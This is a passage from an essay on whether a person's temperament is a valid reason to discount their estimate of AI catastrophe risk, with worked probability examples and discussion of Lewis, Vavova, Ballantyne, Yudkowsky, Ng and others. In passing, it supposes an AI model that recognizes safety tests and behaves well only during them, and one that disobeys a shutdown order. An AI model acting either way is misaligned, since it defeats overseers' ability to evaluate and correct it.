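The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, and had also given higher probabilities of extinction. But both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters therefore underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in green technology, which is hard to attribute to general optimism or pessimism about technology.

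Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule of predicting that nothing would change. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly. People who expect little to happen do well on such questions.

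The institute also compared people's short-run accuracy with their estimates of various long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried about the future of humanity. A weak link is still possible. Even if the analysis included all 169 participants, a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true one of up to about 0.15 in either direction, and 38 questions give only a noisy measure of skill. More questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

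AI continued to advance faster than most forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these problems, which its AI agents had found. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

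"Almost everyone" is a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast was that AI would score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025. The actual score was 40.7%. The median was also nearly right on a test of AI research skills and fairly close on two other tests, but it was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking ability. Todd predicted in August 2025 that AI would reach only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September 2026.

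### Why fast progress isn't good or bad news

These scores don't show whether optimists or pessimists were right about AI, partly because both words have more than one meaning. The Forecasting Research Institute calls the superforecasters "more pessimistic" than the experts because they expected lower benchmark scores, but in arguments about extinction the same superforecasters count as the optimists because they consider it less likely. When Todd says his revenue forecast for AI companies may have been "overoptimistic", he means only that it may have been too high.

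Whether people welcome rapid progress depends on what they think AI will do. A cheerful woman who hopes that AI will cure her illness and an anxious man who fears that it will escape human control might both predict that it will pass a difficult test next year, and they would get the same score. A gloomy person might instead expect slow progress because they think that most inventions disappoint. Since a benchmark forecast doesn't reveal the forecaster's temperament, its accuracy isn't evidence that any of these temperaments makes people better forecasters.

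The results matter for arguments that depend on how fast AI progresses. If someone gave a low p(doom) because they thought powerful AI was many decades away, faster progress is a reason to raise it, whether or not they are anxious. But someone who gave a low figure because they expect advanced AI to be easy to control has learned little from a mathematics score.

Forecasts about AI's consequences would be a better test of temperament, especially forecasts of outcomes that most people agree are bad. Todd says, for example, that most forecasters, including him, expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and he thinks they were right. People who predicted mass unemployment by 2026 were too pessimistic on that question, even if they were right about the speed of progress.

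### Correcting one's own lean

People can find out whether they are too pessimistic without a personality test, by writing down probabilities for bad events and later checking whether those events happened less often than they predicted.

Suppose Fay has forecast 80 bad events, such as layoffs at her company and delays to her trains. Her forecasts averaged 30%, but only 16 of the events (20%) happened, so her measured lean is 10 points towards pessimism. If she had no lean, the chance of 16 or fewer events happening would be about 3%, assuming that the events were independent and she gave each one 30%. If she had made only 20 forecasts and 4 had come true, her measured lean would be the same, but the chance of 4 or fewer happening would be 24%, and she would be wise to wait for more evidence.

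The simplest correction is to subtract 10 points from each new forecast. This turns a 30% forecast into 20%, but it would also turn a 5% forecast into −5%. Fay could instead correct the odds. A probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so she would multiply her odds by

(1/4) ÷ (3/7) ≈ 0.58.

The two corrections agree at 30%, where her record is most informative, but not elsewhere.

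| Fay's first estimate | After subtracting 10 points | After multiplying the odds by 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 10% | 12.7% |
| 10% | 0% | 6.1% |
| 5% | Impossible | 3.0% |
| 1% | Impossible | 0.6% |

If Fay's p(doom) is 10%, one correction lowers it to zero and the other leaves it above 5%. She could choose between them by checking how often events happened when she gave them about a 10% chance. If her p(doom) were 0.1%, she would need thousands of forecasts near 0.1% for the same check.

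Todd had tended to underestimate AI progress, and he corrected this by looking for the reasons. His early forecasts had often fallen halfway between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one, and the faster one continued. He had also not fully appreciated that on these tests a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He writes that his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes. Simply raising every number would also have raised his revenue forecast, which may already be too high. His formal record covers only five forecasts. Two outcomes fell outside the ranges he gave, both because he expected too little, but two misses would fall on the same side half the time by chance.

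It is doubtful whether a correction learned from ordinary events would work for p(doom). Atanasov and Himmelstein split each Good Judgment forecaster's questions at random and found that calibration errors on the two halves correlated at 0.67. They also report that, among Tetlock's political experts, the correlation was 0.53 between short-term and long-term questions and 0.39 between questions inside and outside an expert's specialty. These errors include overconfidence as well as a tendency to estimate too high or too low, but the correlations suggest that a correction becomes less reliable as the new questions differ more from the old ones.

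Fay can allow for this by correcting only partially. If leans on the two kinds of question correlate at 0.39, are equally spread out, and average zero across people, her 10-point lean on familiar questions implies a lean of about 4 points on the unfamiliar ones. She would then lower a 20% estimate to about 16%. But nobody knows the correlation for p(doom), which concerns a longer period than any of Tetlock's questions and an event that has never happened.

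People may also be gloomier about some subjects than others. *Psychometric properties of the Probability Bias Measure* found that a single general factor accounted for less than half of the variation in people's estimates, both for good events and for bad ones. The researchers suggest that some people may judge social events differently from health-related ones. Fay might be too gloomy about trains and layoffs because she remembers the worst days, yet too cheerful about AI because she has never seen it do any harm. In that case, lowering her p(doom) would make it less accurate.

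## When temperament is a reason to discount a belief

Fay can correct for her own lean because she has a record of it. People who dismiss someone else's fear of AI, or someone else's calm, rarely have such a record. They usually have only an impression of the person's temperament, and they rely on the debunking argument to justify discounting the person's belief. Whether that works depends partly on whether the person has given only an opinion, which a listener can only trust or distrust, or an argument that anyone with enough knowledge can check.

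### The genetic fallacy, ad hominem and Bulverism

Many people would reject the debunking argument as an example of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating a belief's origin as proof that it is true or false. Suppose a nightmare convinces a man that a certain AI model will disobey an order to shut down. Engineers can test this by giving the model the order, and the nightmare has no bearing on the result.

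But the origin of a belief can still be evidence about it. Vavova gives the examples of someone who learns that their favourite biology textbook is badly out of date, and someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe Portland is the capital of Maine. Both should become less confident, though neither has learned anything about biology or Maine.

An ad hominem argument answers a claim by criticizing the person who makes it. If an anxious researcher points out that an AI model can recognize a safety test and behave well only during the test, calling her anxious doesn't fix that flaw. But a lawyer may ask about the eyesight of a witness who says she recognized the defendant from 100 metres away, because the jury has only her word and her eyesight affects how reliable it is.

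In *God in the Dock*, the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis complained of a more specific habit, in which people assume an opponent is wrong and then explain how he came to be so silly. He named it Bulverism in the 1940s, after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man."

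Lewis asks us to suppose he has done his accounts and thinks he has a lot of money in the bank. We can find out whether this is wishful thinking by checking his sums, not by studying his wishes. His psychology matters only if the sums are wrong, when it may help explain the mistake.

He also noticed that anyone can argue the way Bulver does. A comfortable clergyman had a motive to tell poor workers that heaven would reward them, and a modern man has a motive to deny that the morality he rejects has any eternal basis. Both would have these motives whether or not Christianity was true.

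Lewis is right that we should check the sums when we can, but he goes too far in saying that examining his psychological condition can never settle anything. If he had lost his accounts, the bank were closed, and he had overestimated his balance in nine of the past ten months, it would be unwise to lend him money on his word. A forecast of AI catastrophe falls between sums we can check and a balance we can't, because people can check parts of the reasoning but not the outcome in advance.

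### When a cause is a sign of error

Lewis distinguished the causes of a belief from the reasons for it, and held that a belief is worthless if causes alone can explain it. He concluded that thought must have reasons and no causes, and went on to argue for the supernatural. A pocket calculator is a counterexample to his premise. Electric currents fully explain its answers, but the answers are still reliable because its designers made the currents follow the rules of arithmetic.

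The cause of a belief can also be a reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, explains that he thinks his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory helps cause his belief and also justifies it, so "You just believe that because you remember his name" would be a strange accusation. "You just believe that because you're anxious" sounds more damaging because anxiety isn't a reason to think that AI is dangerous.

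Vavova argues that the second kind of remark matters only if it gives the person evidence of error. In one of her examples, you take part in an experiment in which you watch a short video, then read data on whether pets help chronically ill old people. The data convince you that they do, so you buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters write to say that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues meant to make them read the data a particular way. Everyone who saw the cues came to believe what the experimenters intended. The experimenters can't tell you which video you saw.

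It would be absurd to reason that because pets do help, and you believe they do, you must have been lucky enough to see the ordinary video. You have learned that someone quite probably showed you hidden cues. An experimenter who shares your belief doesn't need to worry that this happened to her, because she knows only that it is possible, as almost anything is.

Vavova doesn't calculate how much less confident you should be, but some invented numbers show how one might. Suppose you began at 50%, and that someone who saw the ordinary video would be convinced with probability 0.8 if pets help and 0.2 if they don't. If you knew you had seen that video, you should be 80% confident. Someone who saw the cues would be convinced either way. With an even chance of having seen them, your chance of ending up convinced is

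0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 if pets help, and

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 if they don't.

Your confidence should therefore be 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. It would be 66% if you had a 30% chance of having seen the cues, and 55% if you had a 70% chance. If you were certain you had seen them, it would only fall back to the 50% you started with, because you would have lost your reason to believe that pets help without gaining a reason to believe that they don't.

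Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or the arguments for it. This makes both premises of the debunking argument harder to establish than they first appear.

Premise 1 is that temperament shifts what people believe about AI risk. To correct a particular person's estimate, a critic needs to know roughly how far and in which direction temperament shifted it. The hidden cues convinced everyone who saw them, but the usual correlation between neuroticism and fear of AI is so small that knowing someone is neurotic does little to explain why they are afraid.

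Premise 2 is that the shift has nothing to do with the truth. Under Vavova's rule, the critic needs a reason to think that anxiety makes people's estimates *worse*, not just that it is no evidence about AI. People with many depressive symptoms have been too pessimistic when predicting their own next month, which gives them a reason to doubt similar predictions. This is a much weaker reason to doubt their beliefs about AI, and there is hardly any evidence either way for people who are only a bit gloomy.

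An anxious woman may answer that her anxiety helps her notice dangers that others miss. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought people could regard such an influence as lucky if it led them to believe what their evidence supports. Under Vavova's rule, the woman can't show that she was lucky by pointing out that AI is dangerous and that she noticed. But she could point to a record of spotting other dangers that calmer people missed. A calm man who says his calmness improves his judgment needs the same kind of evidence.

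### Whether the argument proves too much

Every belief has causes, many of them irrelevant to its truth. If such causes always undermined beliefs, we would have to give up nearly all of them, including the belief that irrelevant causes undermine beliefs. Lewis made this point against Freudians and Marxists who thought that hidden wishes or class interests tainted everyone's thinking. They can't dismiss other people's thoughts on this ground without also dismissing Freud's and Marx's. Their best option is to say that only some thoughts are tainted, but then they have to show which.

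Vavova discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard in 1961. He later realized that philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between two kinds of truth, while those trained at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen had thought the two schools equally good, so he had no independent reason to think that his own was right. Vavova concludes that he should have become less confident in his view. But if he had known that Harvard's professors were far more charismatic than Oxford's, he could reasonably have suspected that it was Harvard's students who had been unduly influenced.

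The objection is much stronger against a stricter rule that would require people to revise a belief unless they can show independently that they are not mistaken. Nobody can show that they aren't a brain in a vat without relying on the experiences that the vat would produce. According to Vavova, White distrusts demands for independent support because they lead to general scepticism in this way. Vavova's own rule avoids the problem because it applies only when someone has positive evidence of error. The fact that temperament influenced a person's p(doom) is not, by itself, such evidence.

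White also suspects that worries about irrelevant influences are really worries about disagreement. On this view, Cohen is bothered because equally clever people at Harvard think he is wrong. Vavova replies that the worry can remain when everybody agrees, for instance if a dictator has brainwashed the whole population. Likewise, if evolution had given all humans too hopeful a temperament, their agreement that the future looks safe would not be reassuring.

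Another way to resist the debunking argument is permissivism, the view that the same evidence can rationally support more than one conclusion. Perhaps a gloomy person and a cheerful one can start with different probabilities and both be reasonable. But Vavova points out that people can break their own standards. Someone who intends to treat good and bad news alike, but accepts alarming claims on rumour and demands strong evidence for hopeful ones, is irrational by those standards. Two people can also be equally rational but not equally accurate, and a listener who wants to know how dangerous AI is cares mostly about accuracy.

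### Critics have temperaments too

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) examines how someone might establish that an opponent is biased. Some people reason that they are right, so their opponent must be wrong, and only bias could explain the error. This is close to Bulverism, and it would let people dismiss even opponents who know far more than they do. Inferring bias from an opponent's error is more reasonable when the evidence is overwhelming, as it is against members of the Flat Earth Society who have seen photographs of the Earth from space. Predictions about AI over the next century can't be checked against evidence of that kind.

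A more promising approach is to start with something known to distort judgment. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a school music contest, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat thinks the opposite, and then you learn he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without assuming that Kirsten was better, because parents are rarely impartial about their children.

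But Ballantyne adds that if the father is a professional contest judge, specially trained to avoid favouritism, his being a father is no longer enough to show bias. Ballantyne calls factors that offset a bias "enlightening", and doubts that people usually look for them in those who disagree with them. An anxious person might have one too, such as years of checking and correcting their predictions. A critic who learns only that the person is anxious doesn't know whether they have such a factor.

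Critics may also misjudge how anxious someone is, because people tend to explain others' behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. In Ballantyne's example, onlookers see a cyclist crash and assume he is reckless, when he may just have been late for an appointment. Similarly, a safety researcher who looks tense at a conference may only be nervous about giving a talk.

The last approach Ballantyne considers is for critics to decide that they are unbiased, so the other side must be the one in error. The philosopher Richard Fumerton admits that he reasons roughly like this, and that it risks making him sound "like a bit of a jerk". Psychologists have found that most people see bias much more readily in others than in themselves, a tendency called the bias blind spot. People judge others by what they do but judge themselves by looking inward, where a biased thought feels like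 any other. Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler gave observers detailed reports of what other people had been thinking. The observers believed the reports were accurate but still attributed more bias to those people than to themselves.

Ballantyne compares such critics to a pilot at high altitude who knows that a lack of oxygen can ruin her judgment without her noticing. She can't trust her fuel calculations just because she feels clear-headed, so she needs an oxygen detector. Critics who feel impartial likewise need some outside check, such as a forecasting record. Ballantyne doubts that most people can remove their own biases by effort alone. Psychologists often recommend arguing against one's first judgment, but this sometimes makes people more certain of it.

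Critics can be right that their opponents are biased even if they are biased themselves. But a critic who uses the debunking argument against someone else has to apply the same standard to themselves, and any allowance for training or a good record has to apply to both. Ballantyne concludes that people can dismiss their opponents as biased less often than they would like, so disagreement should usually make them less confident.

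### Taking someone's word

When a listener's only evidence is what another person says, that person's lean matters, and probability theory shows how much.

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a new AI system poses a high risk, and otherwise the risk is low. You ask someone who has studied the system, and they either voice alarm or reassure you. A neutral person voices alarm with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.2 if it is low. By Bayes' rule,

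new odds = old odds × (chance of alarm if the risk is high ÷ chance of alarm if it is low).

Your old odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The neutral person's alarm multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, which raises the odds to 1 and the probability to 50%. The table shows the same calculation for a pessimist, who often voices alarm even when the risk is low, and an optimist, who rarely does even when it is high. If the person is reassuring instead, the calculation uses the chances of *not* voicing alarm.

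| Speaker | Chance of alarm if risk is high | Chance of alarm if risk is low | Your estimate after alarm | Your estimate after reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% | 6% |
| Pessimist | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| Optimist | 0.4 | 0.05 | 67% | 14% |

The pessimist's alarm is much weaker evidence than the neutral person's, but it still raises your estimate from 20% to 27%. Ignoring it makes sense only if you believe she is just as likely to voice alarm when the risk is low as when it is high. People who say "she would say that anyway" are claiming this, and they seldom have evidence for it.

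Her reassurance moves you as far as the neutral person's does. Her chances of voicing alarm, 0.9 and 0.6, are the same as a participant's chances of being convinced in the pet experiment. She behaves like someone who reports as a neutral person would half the time and voices alarm whatever the facts the other half, so she reassures you only when she is reporting neutrally.

The optimist's alarm is the most persuasive statement in the table because he holds back three quarters of the neutral person's false alarms but only half of the true ones. If he held back half of both, he would still voice alarm less often than the neutral person, but his alarm would be no more persuasive. His chances of voicing it would be 0.4 when the danger is real and 0.1 when it isn't, so the ratio would still be 4 and his alarm would move you to 50%, as the neutral person's does. "Even the optimists are worried"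 is therefore a good argument only if optimists hold back a larger share of false alarms than of true ones.

These speakers lean much more strongly than a personality score would justify assuming. If temperament raised both of the neutral person's chances of alarm by four points, roughly the gap associated with high neuroticism in the public surveys, the chances would rise from 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.84 and 0.24, and an alarm would move you to 47% rather than 50%. A larger discount requires better evidence about the speaker, such as a record of false alarms.

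How you came to hear from someone can matter more than their temperament. Ballantyne notes that a juror may discount even an unbiased expert witness because a lawyer picked that expert to support one side. Suppose a journalist interviews ten neutral people who judge the AI system independently, then quotes one who is alarmed. If the risk is high, the journalist is almost certain to find someone to quote. If it is low, each person still has a 20% chance of being alarmed, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%. The quotation should therefore raise your probability that the risk is high only from 20% to about 22%, less than the pessimist's alarm would if you had chosen to ask her. The same problem arises when a company quotes the one calm expert it could find.

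### Checking the argument

A speaker's temperament matters much less if they also explain why they are alarmed. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a delinquent teenager who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If a listener has nothing else to go on, it makes sense to believe the geologist. But if both then present equally good technical arguments, with references that check out, and the listener can understand the arguments, the geologist's advantage mostly disappears.

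Yudkowsky explains this with a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. When it is on, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%, but someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, whether or not they also know that it is night. Night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, so knowing whether the sprinkler is on "screens off" the time of day.

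In the same way, the truth affects what an expert believes through the arguments and evidence that the expert has seen. Temperament adds another influence:

truth → arguments → person's belief ← temperament

If you know only that someone is alarmed, either a good argument or a gloomy temperament might be the cause. Yudkowsky has a helpful example with two dice. The number on one die normally tells you nothing about the other, but if you know that they add up to 7 and that the first shows a 6, the second must show a 1. Likewise, if you know that someone is alarmed and then learn that they are very gloomy, it becomes less likely that they have a good argument. Once you have examined the argument itself, you no longer need to guess how good it is, so their gloom has nothing more to tell you. In symbols,

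P(true | argument, belief, temperament) = P(true | argument).

This only works if you can follow the argument. Otherwise, as Yudkowsky says, technical arguments are "just impressive noises", and you are still relying on the speaker's word. You can also be wrong about whether you have understood the argument. And you need all of it, but what someone writes down may be only a small part of what convinced them.

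Yudkowsky also accepts that authority never becomes completely irrelevant. An expert is more likely to know about evidence on the other side, and some steps in an argument rest on intuitions that a listener couldn't form without the expert's thirty years of experience.

Steps that rest on judgment are especially important for AI risk, because temperament can affect them without causing a logical error. Suppose an author argues that a catastrophe requires three things to happen, and gives each a 50% chance if the previous ones have happened. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.5³ = 12.5%. A slightly gloomier author who gives each one 60% gets 0.6³ = 21.6%. Readers can check that both authors multiplied correctly. But if they accept the 50% or the 60% because the author seems sensible, they are trusting the author's judgment on three premises, and the author's temperament matters again.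 Readers who have their own evidence about each step can use their own estimates instead.

### Arguments that nobody looked for

Temperament can also influence which arguments a person looks for. A pessimist may spend years collecting reasons to expect a disaster and never look for reasons to expect a good outcome, and an optimist may do the reverse. Either may end up with arguments that are individually sound but misleading as a whole.

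Suppose you start at 20% and a pessimist gives you six sound arguments that AI is dangerous. The arguments are independent of each other, and each multiplies the odds by 1.5. Your odds rise from 0.25 to

0.25 × 1.5⁶ ≈ 2.85,

which is a probability of 74%. But suppose there are also four equally strong arguments on the other side, which the pessimist never looked for. Together they cancel four of the six, and the odds become

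0.25 × 1.5² ≈ 0.56,

or a probability of 36%. You could check all six of the pessimist's arguments, find no mistakes, and still end up with an estimate about twice as high as it should be.

Knowing the author's temperament does help here, even though you can check every argument. It is a reason to search for arguments on the other side, or to ask someone with the opposite temperament to search. It doesn't justify subtracting a fixed amount from the 74%, because you don't know how many arguments are missing, if any. If a thorough search turns up nothing, you can stay near 74%, however gloomy the author is.

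## Psychological explanations in the AI debate and how to assess them

Writers on both sides of the AI debate have published long psychological explanations of their opponents' views. Most are more careful than the insults quoted in the first section, and many admit that the other side also has real arguments. The debunking argument and the research on temperament suggest five questions to ask about any such explanation:

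- Is there evidence that the person or group has the trait?
- Does the trait predict the belief, and how strongly?
- Would the explanation fit equally well if the belief were true?
- Does it apply equally to the other side?
- Does it support premise 1 (that something shifts the belief), premise 2 (that the shift has nothing to do with the truth), or neither?

People often forget to ask whether a psychological explanation for a belief would also fit if the belief were true. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, they would get attention and funding for warning about it, and some people would refuse to believe them. The same would happen if the astronomers were mistaken, so neither the attention nor the disbelief helps anyone decide whether the asteroid is real.

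### Explanations of why people are worried

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in The Batch, the AI researcher Andrew Ng asked why some people who know a lot about AI warn of human extinction. He pointed mostly to incentives. Companies that train large models can use fear to push for rules that burden their competitors. Entrepreneurs can use it to impress investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Warnings also attract attention and create business for firms that help AI developers comply with new laws. Ng added that he had seen people begin with mild warnings, receive praise and become more alarmist. He thinks some then keep going because they feel obliged to be consistent with their earlier statements.

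Ng doesn't name these people, so readers can't check how common the pattern is. Even if it is common, the wish to be consistent mainly weakens the evidence from *repeated* warnings. In the previous section's example, a neutral person's alarm raised a listener's estimate from 20% to 50%, and a second, independent alarm would raise it to 80%. If the same person would have repeated the warning whatever they had learned since, the estimate should stay at 50%. The wish to be consistent is no reason to discount the first warning, because the person had not yet taken a position to be consistent with.

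Sceptics make public commitments too. Max Tegmark recalls in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023) that in 2016 Ng compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A wish to be consistent could have kept Ng sceptical, as it could have kept others alarmed. Ng himself writes that a particular person's motives are hard to guess, declares his own support for open-source AI, and concludes that arguments about substantive issues "carry the most weight".

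In June 2025, a LessWrong user called Valentine suggested a deeper cause in the post *Consider chilling out in 2028*. He thinks there is a real concern about AI, but suspects that the desperation he hears when people discuss it comes from elsewhere. He writes that many very smart people may have suffered a trauma before they could speak, such as not being held, and that the pain may still affect how they see the world. In his account, when they tell each other how terrible things are, they feel heard but not comforted, so they "cry" louder.

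Valentine gave no evidence that people worried about AI have suffered more early trauma than others, or that such trauma raises p(doom). He said he wasn't sure that any of this was happening. One commenter found the idea "too much like Bulverism". Valentine replied that he didn't mean that anyone who disagreed with him was automatically wrong. Another commenter pointed out that people outside LessWrong make the same arguments about AI, and asked how those arguments could become wrong when LessWrong users make them too.

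Valentine proposed a check on his view. If January 2028 feels much like 2025, with people still growing more alarmed but no disaster, he thinks those people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, but that doesn't refute him, because he never denied that it was advancing.

The problem with his check is that many of the people he is writing about also expected a quiet 2028. One commenter replied that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 the likeliest period. Suppose there is a 20% chance of something unmistakably terrible by January 2028 if the worried are right, and a 2% chance if trauma has distorted their judgment. Someone who began by considering the two equally likely should respond to a quiet 2028 by lowering the chance that the worried are right only from 50% to

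0.8 / (0.8 + 0.98) ≈ 45%.

Sigal Samuel's Vox essay *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview* is about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Samuel uses "worldview" to mean a coherent set of assumptions, ways of interpreting evidence, predictions and values. Despite the title, she applies the idea to both sides. She found many of the book's arguments "alarmingly compelling", then found the opposing case compelling too. She compares the experience to looking at the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit.

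This differs from an explanation by temperament, because people can examine assumptions and values directly. Samuel recommends doing so, since a faulty part can be hard to notice when the whole story fits together. Her point also counts against extreme confidence. Yudkowsky has put the probability that superintelligence would kill everyone at 99.5%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that his worldview contains a serious mistake, and that the probability would be 20% if it did. The overall figure is then

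0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 92%.

The same doubt about a sceptic who says 1% would raise that figure to 2.9%, nearly tripling it.

Yudkowsky and Soares summarize their argument in *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the website for their book. They say that researchers are trying to build AI far smarter than humans and will probably succeed, that current methods give people little ability to choose what such an AI will aim for, and that most possible aims would be bad for humanity. Critics can dispute this argument without explaining why Yudkowsky and Soares believe it. For example, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by the founders of an AI company, complains that the book relies on parables and vague theory and doesn't lay out its premises clearly.

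### Explanations of why people aren't worried

Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, compares the public's reaction to AI with the film *Don't Look Up*, in which people ignore an approaching comet. He accuses many AI experts, including some who work on safety, of "superintelligence denial". He writes that a cynic might quote Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. He also suggests "more innocent explanations". People find it hard to predict exponential growth, to fear what they have never experienced, and to notice a greater threat behind an immediate one.

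The financial ties are easy to document. But Tegmark notes that safety and ethics researchers also get money from big technology companies, directly or through non-profits, so this funding alone can't explain why some researchers are worried and others aren't. His point about exponential growth is more useful because it identifies a specific error that would make forecasts too low. Readers can check someone's past forecasts for that error, and forecasts of AI progress have usually been too low. The error only affects estimates of how fast AI will progress, not judgments about whether people can control it.

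Louis Rosenberg calls talk of an AI bubble a "societal defense mechanism". He thinks people are in denial, the first stage of grief, because humans may soon no longer be the most intelligent beings on Earth. The lawyer Richard Stevens replied to a similar article by Rosenberg in *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (Mind Matters, 2026). He objected that the article named no denialists and confused denialism, the rejection of established facts, with denial, an emotional response to something unpleasant. Pointing out AI systems' mistakes isn't denialism, though claiming that the systems never improve would be. Stevens calls the accusation of denialism "poisoning the well", meaning that it prejudices readers against critics before they have heard the criticism.

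Rosenberg was right that AI was still improving quickly, but that doesn't show the people who disagreed were grieving. His own article contains a simpler explanation, that casual users judged OpenAI's GPT-5 by its surface flaws and overlooked what it could do.

The political scientist Yascha Mounk handles the same accusation better. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, he first answers the claims that AI is incompetent, that it only repeats patterns of words, and that it will have little economic effect. Only then does he call attempts to play AI down "little more than cope". This is the order Lewis recommended. But the remark about coping doesn't strengthen his case, whether his answers are good or bad. Like Rosenberg, he writes mainly about people who doubt AI's power rather than its dangers.

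Ivanov, the psychotherapist from the first section, illustrates his explanations with invented characters in *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI*. Alan, a manager at a technology company, avoids thinking about extinction because it threatens his career and his plans to buy his wife's dream house. Joep, a scientist whose mother never showed him affection, learned to cope with distress by telling himself that everything was fine. Ada, a young researcher, leaves the slides about extinction out of her talk because she fears looking foolish. Ivanov says there are also rational arguments for dismissing the risk, which he sets aside. His stories make the explanations easy to imagine, but they aren't evidence that many real sceptics are like Alan, Joep or Ada.

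Yudkowsky and Soares also offer psychological explanations. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, they believe that even scientists are "in denial about how hard the alignment problem is". In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they discuss Thomas Midgley, who gave himself lead poisoning with the lead he insisted was safe. But they add that the case of the AI companies is less simple, since many of their chief executives openly acknowledge the danger. A failure to admit the risk therefore doesn't explain why those executives keep building AI.

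### The same cause for opposite beliefs

Several of these explanations attribute opposite beliefs to the same cause. Valentine traces alarm about AI to mothers who didn't hold their infants, and Ivanov traces calm about it to a boy's cold mother. Valentine's father used to say that people predict the end of the world because they can't face their own deaths, but *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) attributes the public's indifference to extinction warnings partly to people avoiding reminders of death. Rosenberg places the sceptics in the first stage of grief, while Benjamin Bratton, in Noema's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief*, applies the stages to many reactions to AI and assigns depression to those who foresee catastrophe.

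Each of these explanations could be true of somebody, because people respond differently to the same experience. But if having a cold mother can make people either alarmed or calm about AI, learning that a researcher had one gives no reason to adjust that researcher's risk estimate up or down. To find out whether early neglect tends to push people one way, someone would have to measure it in many people and compare it with their p(doom).

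None of the writers in the table below reports a measured link between the proposed cause and beliefs about AI risk. The closest evidence is the weak correlation between neuroticism and attitude to AI in the public surveys. Every explanation except Tegmark's point about exponential growth would fit equally well if the belief it explains were true. The explanations differ more on the other three questions.

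| Explanation | Evidence of the trait or influence | Counterpart on the other side | Premise supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng: rewards and consistency | His observations of unnamed people | Sceptics' public commitments | Premise 1, weakly |
| Valentine: early trauma | Personal impressions | Ivanov's cold mother | Neither |
| Samuel: worldview | The book and interviews | She applies it to both sides | Neither |
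| Tegmark: salaries | Known sources of funding | Safety researchers' salaries | Premise 1, weakly |
| Tegmark: exponential growth | Forecasts that were too low | Assuming that fast growth will never slow | Both, but only for the speed of progress |
| Louis Rosenberg: grief | None | Bratton's later stages | Neither |
| Ivanov: denial | Invented characters | Valentine's early trauma | Neither |

### Temperament, incentives and group loyalty

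A gloomy temperament, financial incentives and loyalty to a group should produce different evidence, though critics often combine them into one accusation of bias. Temperament is fairly stable and affects views on many subjects, so a gloomy person should also tend to be gloomy about nuclear war and the climate. Incentives change when people change jobs, and they can alter what someone says without altering what they think. Loyalty to a group should make people agree with it even on questions that have little to do with each other.

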